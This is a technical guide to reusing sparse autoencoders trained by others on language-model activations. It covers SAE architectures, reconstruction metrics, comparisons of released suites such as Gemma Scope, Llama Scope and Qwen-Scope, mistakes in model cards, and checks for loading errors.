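# Reusing sparse autoencoders trained by others: the assumptions that come with them and how to check them

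## What a released sparse autoencoder contains and what its user takes on trust

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers try to match features to recognisable concepts, such as French text, insecure code or the refusal of a request. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People use them to find out which concepts a model represents, to change its output by adjusting a feature (steering), and to detect a behaviour by measuring a feature (monitoring).

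Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, so most people who use SAEs to steer or monitor models download ones that others have trained. They get a file of weights, often with a short description of each feature. Whoever trained the SAE chose the model, the text and the dictionary size, among other things. A user who knows how those choices affect the features is more likely to notice when one of the choices is wrong for the job.

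### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. Most current models are transformers, whose layers have two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

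h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The running total h is the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. An SAE works at one activation site, meaning one point in one layer. That point may be the residual stream or the output of an attention module or MLP.

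The individual numbers in such a list are often hard to interpret. Early work on single neurons found that many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many numbers, and fits in extra directions by making them only nearly perpendicular. Reading single numbers is also difficult in the residual stream because nothing in the computation singles out the individual coordinates. One could rotate the axes, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get an equivalent model.

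Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. The idea that concepts are directions also holds for only some concepts. Anyone who uses an SAE accepts that idea as a working approximation, whichever release they choose.

### From activation to code and back

Suppose the activation h has n numbers and the dictionary has M features, with M much larger than n. M is the dictionary's width. The SAE computes

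f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one feature's encoder direction, and its dot product with h gives a score for how strongly that direction is present. The bias b_enc shifts the scores, and the activation function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The resulting M numbers are the code, f(h). The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction d_i, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code, plus a constant vector b_dec.

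Training runs over millions or billions of tokens and adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, on codes that use too many features. Neither term measures whether features correspond to concepts. Researchers hope that training a dictionary to reconstruct activations from few features will make those features meaningful.

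Released dictionaries differ mostly in the activation function σ and the sparsity penalty S. The oldest design uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the code's entries. The trainer would rather penalise the number of active features, but that count gives no gradient to train on, so L1 is used instead. Halving every entry of the code halves the L1 penalty while the same features stay active, so training pushes the entries below their proper size. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that training could also reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Trainers usually prevent this by holding each decoder direction at length 1.

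TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses the number of active features directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however much there is in it to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the B × k largest scores across a batch of B tokens, so a token with more to describe can use more than k features and one with less can use fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation in each of many batches.

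JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ_i. With z_i for the feature's score,

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate a separate threshold by noting that a feature's score is often a little above zero when its concept is absent. Plain ReLU lets that noise through, and removing it requires lowering the bias, which also lowers the score when the concept is present. A separate threshold removes the noise and leaves large scores unchanged. Training penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds. The trainer still cannot set this number in advance and has to search for the penalty weight λ that produces it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, make this easier with a penalty that grows as the number moves away from a chosen target.

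### Sparsity and error in numbers

Three figures usually describe a released dictionary. L0 is the average number of active features per token:

L0 = average over tokens of (number of non-zero entries in f(h))

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with that of a very lazy alternative, which predicts the mean activation h̄ every time:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

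An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation, and the value can exceed 1 if the SAE does worse than that.

A toy sparse autoencoder illustrates all of this. Its input activations have two numbers each, and its dictionary has three features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder directions are the same three vectors, the biases are zero, and the activation function is TopK with k = 1. The data are three tokens with a mean activation of (2, 2).

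| Token | h | Scores | Code | ĥ | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 4) | 2, 4, 4.4 | (0, 0, 4.4) | (2.64, 3.52) | 0.64 | 4 |
| B | (4, 1) | 4, 1, 3.2 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 5 |

L0 is 1, and the FVU is 1.64 ÷ 14, or about 0.12. If BatchTopK handled the three tokens as one batch with the same k, it would keep the scores 4.4, 4 and 4, which gives two features to A, one to B and none to C. The weights need the activation function they were trained with. If someone loaded them with plain ReLU by mistake, it would keep every positive score. The reconstruction of token A would then be (4.64, 7.52), and the FVU would rise to 2.16, more than twice the error of guessing the mean.

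FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, though some matter far more than others to what the model does next. Loss recovered gets at this by running the model. It uses cross-entropy (CE), the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lays out the procedure: run the model untouched, run it again with the activation at the SAE's site replaced by zeros, and run it a third time with the activation replaced by ĥ. Then

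loss recovered = (CE_zero − CE_SAE) ÷ (CE_zero − CE_clean)

A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the real activation, and 0 means that it predicts no better than it would with the activation deleted.

Gao and colleagues argue that the problem with loss recovered is its zero point, the loss when the residual stream is deleted. Deleting it damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the loss were 2.0 for the clean run, 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed and 2.5 with the SAE, loss recovered would be 0.95. This is a high score even though the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens instead of 7. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the increase in loss, 0.5 in this example, as delta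 loss.

None of the three figures measures whether a feature means anything. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token. It could hold a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without teaching anyone anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, therefore treats good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

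### Steering, monitoring and labels

Steering uses the decoder. While the model runs, the user adds a multiple α of one feature's decoder direction to the activation at the SAE's site:

h′ = h + α d_i

The later layers then work from h′. A positive α should push the output towards the feature's concept and a negative one away from it. Setting α = −f_i(h) removes the feature's current contribution, and α = c − f_i(h) fixes the feature at the value c. In the toy dictionary, adding feature 3 with α = 5 moves token B from (4, 1) to (7, 5). Lieberum and colleagues note that the size of activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a value of α that works in one place can have no effect, or ruin the text, in another.

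Monitoring uses the encoder. The user picks a threshold t and flags a token when

f_i(h) > t

This t is separate from the threshold θ_i inside a JumpReLU dictionary. The dictionary applies the trainer's θ_i first and removes any trace of the concept too weak to pass it, so the user's alarm cannot detect that trace however low t is.

Monitoring uses a feature's encoder weights and steering uses its decoder weights, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but training then changes the two independently. A feature can therefore detect a concept fairly well but work poorly for steering.

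The weights come without names for the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) labels a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. If all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, that becomes the label. For dictionaries with thousands or millions of features, a language model reads the texts. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model is given texts that activate the feature and writes a description. It is then given a new mixture of random texts and texts that activate the feature, and the label's score is how accurately it predicts which are which from the description alone.

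A bad label can still get a high score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" is much too broad but scores well, and random comparison texts would seldom reveal the problem because few of them contain the word.

### What comes with the download

People reuse released SAEs because training a large suite takes so much compute and storage. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, which took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations. A single SAE takes far less, but still needs substantial storage. By their figures, the activations of 8 billion tokens at a single site and layer of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes. McDougall and colleagues, who trained the successor suite, still describe comprehensive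 suites as resource-intensive compared with simpler tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled activations.

Someone who reuses a sparse autoencoder saves the money needed to train one but inherits the trainer's choices. Preprocessing is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Gao and colleagues subtract each activation vector's mean from its coordinates and scale the result to length 1 before encoding it, so users of their autoencoders have to do the same. Lieberum and colleagues rescale activations during training too, but they then build the scaling into the weights, so users feed in raw activations. Lieberum and colleagues also excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text from training, which makes a feature's behavior on those tokens hard to interpret.

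A sparse autoencoder's width and sparsity affect which features it learns. As a dictionary gets wider, one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. Barez and colleagues imagine a feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks, which may help or hinder depending on what the user wants to detect. Pressure for sparsity can also produce absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. In their example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short" because a feature for that word does. The seed, which determines the random starting weights, has nothing to do with the language model, yet Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat the chance that a feature reappears under another seed as a property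 to measure for each feature.

Most of these failures raise no error message. An encoder multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies a cutoff, so it returns a code for any vector of the right length, regardless of the model, layer or text the vector came from.

| Inherited choice | What the user assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the saved version of the model's weights) | The running model is the one behind the SAE's training data, or close to it | Further training has moved the directions; reconstruction worsens and a feature stops tracking its concept |
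| Training text | The concept came up often enough for the SAE to learn it | The dictionary has no feature for the concept, or only one that mixes it with something more common |
| Site and preprocessing | Activations come from the same layer and point, on the same scale | Features fire in the wrong places or not at all, with no error message |
| Width | The dictionary divides concepts about as finely as the task needs | Too narrow, and one feature covers several concepts; too wide, and a single feature catches only part of the concept |
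| Sparsity | L0 suits the concept | Too low, and a general feature misses cases through absorption; too high, and features fire on much of the text without a clear meaning |
| Seed | Another training run would find the feature again | The feature is an accident of one run, and a finding that rests on it does not replicate |
| Label | The description fits both when the feature fires and what it does to the output | The user steers towards, or raises an alarm about, something else |

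## Reading the record of a released dictionary

A dictionary used with the wrong model or layer usually raises no error, so it is safer to read its record first. The record usually consists of a technical report, the file names, a configuration file and a model card, which is the publisher's description posted with the files on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. These sources sometimes contradict each other.

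The most important entry in the record is the checkpoint. The user needs the model's exact name and size, and whether it is a base model, which has only had pretraining, or an instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions and chat. The training text comes next, along with whether the trainer put it in the model's chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. The site, width and L0 identify the particular file. The number of training tokens, and which tokens the trainer left out, show what the features could have learned. It also helps to know what the licence allows and whether the trainer released copies with other seeds.

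Some small releases are better documented than the large ones. *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, from the Hugging Face user seonglae, offers six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Each file name gives the model, the site (`resid_pre` at block 20), the width (18,432), k (64), what is apparently the seed (42 or 49) and the training text (FineWeb, for example). The names differ only in the seed and the text. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* uses a different method to decompose activations, but its card would be a good template for an SAE card. It identifies the exact revision of both the model and the training text by a hash, which changes whenever the files do, and it states whether layer numbers start at 0.

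### Five suites side by side

Google has released two of the main suites, Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues introduced the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They promised the weights "in the coming months", so a user should check that the files are available before planning to use them.

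In the table, "not given" means that the trainers leave the fact out of their account of the training.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B base; a few layers of 27B base and 9B instruct | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruct | Llama 3.1 8B base | Six base models; Qwen3.5-27B instruct | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B instruct |
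| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Base: same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. Instruct: Gemma's replies to chat prompts | SlimPajama, a public collection | In-house pretraining text | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |
| Chat format | 9B instruct only | Instruct only | No | Not given | Not given |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention, MLP; for 8B, residual stream at layers 0–8 |
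| Width | 16k to 1M | 16k to 1M | 32k, 128k | 32k to 128k | 16k, 65k |
| L0 | Several per site | Targets from 10 to 150 | About 50 | 50 or 100 | 80 or 160 |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Tokens seen | 4, 8 or 16 billion, depending on width | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5, 7 or 9 billion, depending on model |
| Tokens excluded | Start, end and padding | Apparently as in Gemma Scope | Start and end | Those with extremely large activations | Not given |
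| Extra seeds | None listed | One combination of width and L0, at four layers per model | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | See download page | See download page | See download page |

CC-BY-4.0 allows anyone to reuse the Gemma Scope SAEs if they give credit. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the Gemma 2 models have a separate licence, so anyone who steers Gemma 2 with the SAEs has to follow both licences.

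### What "instruct" means

A dictionary for an instruct model may have been trained on text other than conversations. He, Wang and colleagues chose instruct models because they are closer to what people deploy, but ran text from FineWeb-Edu through them. Their features therefore describe how a chat model represents educational web pages, where behaviour such as refusing a request is probably rare. They still found features that make the models refuse more often, so such a dictionary may be useful for chat, but the mismatch is a reason to check before relying on it.

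McDougall and colleagues used training data much closer to real use. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated replies with the Gemma 3 instruct models. To make the instruct dictionaries, they fine-tuned the matching base dictionaries on these chats instead of training new ones from scratch. This makes the two versions easy to compare, but finding the same feature in both is weak evidence that the feature is robust, because the instruct version may have kept it from the base version.

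Lieberum and colleagues trained the few instruct dictionaries in the older Gemma Scope on ordinary pretraining documents in a chat format, not on actual chats. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's reply after it. They also excluded activations at the opening marker, which are much larger than those elsewhere.

The Qwen Team puts "Base" in the names of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries for its six base models, as in `SAE-Res-Qwen3-8B-Base-W64K-L0_50`. The only sign that a dictionary belongs to an instruct model is the absence of that word, as in `SAE-Res-Qwen3.5-27B-W80K-L0_50`. The team trained all of the suite's SAEs, including those for the 27B model, on in-house pretraining text that outsiders cannot inspect. It also filtered out activations with extremely large norms. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these occur most often at the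 first token of a sequence, so a monitor for either model should probably ignore that token.

### Sites, layers and sparsity

Two suites can use the same term for different sites. Lieberum and colleagues use "attention output" for the outputs of the attention heads before the module's final linear transformation, while He, Wang and colleagues use it for the result after that transformation. Layer numbers can also differ by one between suites. Both groups count from 0, but the Qwen Team numbers the layers of a 28-layer model from 1 to 28. And seonglae's `resid_pre` at block 20 is the residual stream entering that block, which is the same as the residual stream leaving block 19.

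Some downloads are transcoders rather than SAEs. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing that input, so a user who scored it as an SAE would get meaningless results. He, Shu and colleagues describe Llama Scope as a suite of 256 SAEs, but a quarter of them are transcoders. The Gemma suites also include transcoders.

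L0 in a file name can be a measured average, an exact count or only a rough range. In Gemma Scope it is a measured average. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* offers five 16k-wide dictionaries for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B instruct, with average L0s of 14, 26, 47, 88 and 186. Some example code loads a "canonical" dictionary. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, a model card for the same suite, "canonical" means only that the dictionary's average L0 is the closest to 100, not that anyone has vetted it. By that rule, the canonical choice among the five layer 9 dictionaries would be the one with an average L0 of 88.

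In Qwen-Scope, sparsity is given as k, the exact number of features active on each token. For the suite's two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, the Qwen Team released a 32k dictionary with k = 50 and a 128k dictionary with k = 100. Width and sparsity change together, so if one dictionary works better, a user cannot tell whether width or sparsity is responsible.

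The "TopK" in the names of Llama Scope's dictionaries describes how they were trained. After training, He, Shu and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 features are active per token on average. Keeping exactly 50 features per token therefore gives different codes from the ones they evaluated. They also cut every training document to 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the error over the last 1,024 was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This decline is mild, but it matters for monitoring long conversations.

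Published scores have the same problem. Explained variance is normally 1 minus FVU, but in Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of its squared distance from the mean. In the toy dictionary, the squared lengths add up to 38, so their formula gives an explained variance of 0.96, while the usual one gives 0.88. A Llama Scope score can therefore look better than a Gemma Scope score even if the SAE is no better.

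### Which Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to start with

Gemma Scope 2 has so many files that its publishers recommend a starting point. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests residual stream dictionaries with a width of 262k and a "medium" L0 for most people who want to steer a model or find features for a behaviour. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for the 4B instruct model, recommends a width of 64k or 256k, also with medium L0. Both 256k and 262k refer to a dictionary with 262,144 (256 × 1,024) features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, shows that the file names use 262k.

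"Small" means an L0 of 10 to 20, and "medium" means 30 to 60. The top label is "big" (90 to 150) in the announcement and "large" (60 to 150) in the card. The exact L0 is in each SAE's `config.json` file.

The recommended setting is available at only four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at those layers with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150 and, for the residual stream, widths up to 1M. At every other layer they offer only widths of 16k and 256k and targets of 10 and 100. A user who needs a particular layer may have to accept a dictionary sparser or denser than recommended.

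Two training choices also affect which features exist. McDougall and colleagues penalised features that fire very often, and they report that this can eliminate features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A concept present in more tokens than that, such as "this text is in English", is therefore unlikely to have a single feature that fires wherever it applies. The team also used a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, so features with low index numbers tend to fire more often than those with high ones.

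### Mistakes in the record

A wrong entry in a dictionary's record can affect how an experiment is designed. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) studied whether SAEs still work after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. They compared Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with new ones they trained on the pruned model. They write that Gemma Scope was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and they used the Pile for their own SAEs to keep the comparison fair.

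Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. They evaluated the SAEs on parts of the Pile, and note in a footnote that they did not use it for training. He, Shu and colleagues also list Gemma Scope's training data as proprietary text from the Gemma 1 source. The dictionaries that Gupte and colleagues compared therefore differ in training text as well as model, and any gap between them could come from either.

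The error may have started on Neuronpedia. The configuration panel on *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, Neuronpedia's page for one of the suite's dictionaries, lists "Dataset: monology/pile-uncopyrighted", which is easily mistaken for the training text. On its page for a single Gemma Scope feature, Neuronpedia labels the same entry "Dataset (Dashboard)", meaning the text that the website searched for examples that activate the feature. The dictionary's panel also gives the architecture as `jumprelu` but the activation function as `relu`, and someone who followed the second entry would leave out the thresholds.

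Google's card for the Gemma 3 4B instruct dictionaries has a different mistake. It describes its example folder, `resid_post`, as containing SAEs for `gemma-v3-270m-pt`, the 270M base model, and its sample code loads layer 12 from that folder. But McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 as the four-layer subset for the 4B model, and the released files fit their list. Neuronpedia's pages for layers 9, 22 and 29 show paths in the 4B instruct folder, and its page for layer 17 shows one in the matching folder for the 4B base model.

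Google probably reused the text of its 270M card. Layer 12 belongs to the 270M subset, and the 4B card also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which the team made only for the 270M and 1B models. Layer 12 of the 4B model is in `resid_post_all`, the folder that covers every layer. The wrong size in the card is fairly harmless, because the two models have activations of different lengths and the code would fail at once. Confusing base with instruct is more dangerous, because the 4B base and instruct models have activations of the same length and the code would run normally.

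In the announcement, Google DeepMind mixes up the same two sizes, attributing its example features first to the 27B instruct model and later to the 270M one. 27B must be right, because several of the examples come from layer 53 and the 270M model has far fewer layers (layer 15 is already about 85% of the way through it).

Comparison tables by other researchers can also be incomplete. The table by He, Wang and colleagues leaves out Gemma Scope 2's 1M width and Qwen-Scope's 128k width, so a reader relying on it would think neither exists.

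A user can open the file to check a dictionary's width and whether it has thresholds. The training text, the excluded tokens and the number of training tokens aren't recorded in the weights, and the trainers' own technical report is a better source for them than a model card, a website or another group's paper. Someone can also tamper with a dictionary file, so its source and hash are worth checking.

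## Loading the dictionary and reproducing its published scores

The best way to find loading mistakes is to repeat a published measurement and compare the results. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* has useful scores to compare against for the 16k-wide dictionary on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Quantity | Published value |
|---|---|
| Loss of the model alone | 2.94 |
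| Loss with the reconstruction in place | 3.05 |
| Loss with the activation ablated | 12.44 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 |
| Average length of the activations | 149 |
| Average length of the reconstructions | 138 |

Loss recovered is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) ÷ (12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99, and delta loss is 0.11.

The model's own loss and the length of its activations don't depend on the dictionary, so they are worth checking first. If the loss is far from 2.94, the user's text, tokens or context length probably differ from Neuronpedia's. If the average activation length is far from 149, the user is probably reading activations from the wrong place or rescaling them.

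### Site and weight processing

The first step is to read activations from the same site the SAE was trained on. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs, notes that libraries use different names for the same point in a model. The residual stream after layer 12 is `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, and the output of `model.layers[12]` in Hugging Face's own library. Hugging Face can also return all the activations as a list, but the list starts with the token embeddings, so the same site is item 13, counting from 0.

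An off-by-one error in the layer is hard to notice. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and FVU gets worse but still looks plausible. For a TopK dictionary, L0 doesn't reveal the error either, because it is always k.

It also helps to print the shape of the weights. SleepyLan reported in an issue on the SAELens repository, *Canonical SAEs missing matching explanations (Gemma-2-2B)*, that a 16k dictionary had only 2,304 features, so its feature numbers didn't match the 16,384 labels on Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have length 2,304, so SleepyLan probably read the wrong dimension of a weight matrix. SAELens stores the encoder with one column per feature, while the usual equations give each feature a row.

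By default, TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights as it loads them, to make the model easier to analyse. The rewritten model makes the same predictions but can have different activations. SAELens recommends loading models with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, because most dictionaries are trained on the unprocessed model's activations. If such a dictionary is run on the rewritten model by mistake, the model's own loss will match the published value but FVU will be too high.

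Gemma Scope's transcoders are an exception to the general advice for SAEs, and a user who follows that advice will give them the wrong inputs. Gemma 2 normalises the input to each MLP and multiplies it by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved that gain into the MLP's weights before they trained the transcoders, so their loading code switches on the TransformerLens step that does the same (`fold_ln`) and switches off two others that don't suit Gemma 2.

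Gemma 3 needs a different loader because TransformerLens's older model class doesn't support it. SAELens has one called `SAETransformerBridge`, which leaves the weights unprocessed but is still in beta.

### Scaling and folded biases

A user has to repeat the trainer's preprocessing unless the trainer has folded it into the weights, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope. During training they divided each raw activation by a constant C, subtracted the decoder bias b_dec and then encoded the result. Before release, they replaced the biases and thresholds with

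b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

On raw activations, every score is then C times as large as in training and so is every threshold, so the same features fire.

For example, suppose that C is 100, the biases are zero, and two features both have a training threshold of 0.5. A raw activation gives them scores of 80 and 20. In training these were 0.8 and 0.2, so only the first feature fired. In the released version the threshold is 50, so again only the first fires. If a user divides the activation by 100, the scores drop to 0.8 and 0.2, both below 50, and neither feature fires. L0 falls to almost zero and the reconstruction is little more than a constant. The opposite mistake is to give raw activations to a dictionary whose scaling is not folded in. Scores of 80 and 20 are both above the threshold of 0.5, so both features fire and L0 is far too high.

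Subtracting a bias that is already folded in shifts each feature's score by a fixed amount on every token, so some features fire almost everywhere and others never do.

SAELens records these choices in two settings, `apply_b_dec_to_input` for the subtraction and `normalize_activations` for the scaling. Both appear in the example configuration in SAELens' *Training SAEs*. The right setting can vary even within one release. *olmo 3 7b think saes* includes some TopK dictionaries for raw activations and others that need layer normalisation each time they run, and their file names differ only in the ending `raw` or `layernorm`. Layer normalisation rescales each token by a different amount, so a trainer cannot fold it into the weights as a constant. If you mix up the two kinds, L0 will still look right because both use TopK.

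The library version also matters. According to a copy of the SAELens change log kept by Safety, a company that scans software packages for vulnerabilities, the SAELens trainer did not always fold in its estimated scaling factor at the end of training. In a later set of changes, the developers began saving this factor with checkpoints made during training, so an older checkpoint may lack a number that the user needs. They also corrected the width listed for some Llama Scope dictionaries.

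Another change in Safety's copy is the option to fold in the lengths of the decoder directions, which sets each direction to length 1 and multiplies the feature's values by the original length. A feature with a decoder length of 2 and a value of 3 becomes one with a length of 1 and a value of 6. The reconstruction is the same, so every published score still matches, but a monitoring threshold or steering strength chosen for the old version is now wrong.

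### Tokens, precision and thresholds

The start token causes some of the largest mismatches. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, on the Gemma Scope discussion page, ShayanShamsi described running a base-model dictionary with a labelled L0 of 68 on Gemma 2 9B instruct. On the first token, 5,245 features fired. On the other 82 tokens, the count ranged from 56 to 155 and averaged 105. Including the first token raises the average to 167.

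These counts probably reflect two separate problems. Lieberum and colleagues left the start token out of training, so the dictionary never learned to encode it, which explains the first count but not the others. A Google researcher replied that instruct models generally have larger activations, which makes more features of a base-model dictionary fire. ShayanShamsi's code counted only values above 1, while L0 counts every value above 0, so the true figures may be even higher.

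The fix for the first token is to leave it out of the averages, as one of the examples in SAELens' guide does. Leaving it out of the model's input is riskier. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variation in a model's activations that lies along a single direction. A high share is a sign of a few extreme values. In Llama 3.1 8B the share was 97%, and it fell to 3% when they excluded the first position. But when they ran the model without a start token, the share was still 91% after the same exclusion. The extreme values had apparently moved to ordinary tokens, where they are harder to filter out. Adding the start token twice is also a mistake, and it can happen when a chat template already includes one.

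Precision is less of a worry. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision and found a negligible difference when they ran both the model and the SAEs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The other common 16-bit format, float16, cannot hold numbers above about 65,500, and exceeding that limit produces infinite or undefined values. Delisle and Tan had to repeat one experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B in bfloat16 because it overflowed in float16.

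Finally, the rule that decides which features fire has to match the one used for the published scores. Running a JumpReLU dictionary with plain ReLU makes L0 too high, and running a BatchTopK dictionary with its training rule instead of its fixed threshold makes the results change with the batch size.

### How close is close enough

Few users can match published scores exactly. Lieberum and colleagues measured Gemma Scope's scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same private distribution as their training text, excluding special tokens. When Delisle and Tan ran 24 Gemma Scope dictionaries on Wikipedia text, in sequences of at most 128 tokens, the measured L0 ranged from 3% below each dictionary's labeled value to 18% above it. A user who tests on different text can probably accept differences of that size.

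In their Llama Scope results, L0 on Wikipedia text was between 29 and 35, although the trainers chose the thresholds to give an average of 50. Wikipedia text may need fewer features, or the thresholds or scaling may differ from what the trainers used. A user who sees this gap should look for its cause before going further.

Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens and rises quickly after that, so testing a dictionary on a few short sentences will make it look better than it is.

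Setup mistakes can also inflate a score. SAELens's `use_error_term` setting adds the SAE's error back to its reconstruction, which restores the original activation exactly. This is useful in some experiments, but if the setting is on during the check, loss recovered will be 1. Similarly, `add_sae` leaves the SAE attached until the user removes it, so a later measurement intended for the model alone may include the SAE.

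| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model's own loss is wrong | Different text, tokenizer, start token or context length; an SAE is still attached |
| The model's loss is right but FVU is too high | Processed weights, a neighbouring layer, or the wrong normalisation for a TopK dictionary |
| L0 is huge on the first token only | The trainer excluded the start token |
| L0 is somewhat high on every token | A base-model dictionary on an instruct model, or text unlike the training text |
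| L0 is far too high on every token | Missing scaling, or ReLU in place of JumpReLU |
| L0 is close to zero | Scaling applied twice |
| Codes change with the batch size | BatchTopK's training rule is still on |
| Loss recovered is exactly 1 | The error term is on |
| Infinite or undefined values | Overflow in float16 |

### How a good score can hide a large error

A user can match every published number and still have a dictionary that misses much of what the model represents. Delisle and Tan explain why most clearly. Many language models produce massive activations, enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token. Early MLPs produce these activations, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

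These values have a large effect on any measure of variance. The direction along which activations vary most is called the first principal component, or PC1. Let w₁ be its share of the total variance. FVU is an average over directions, weighted by variance, so it splits into two parts:

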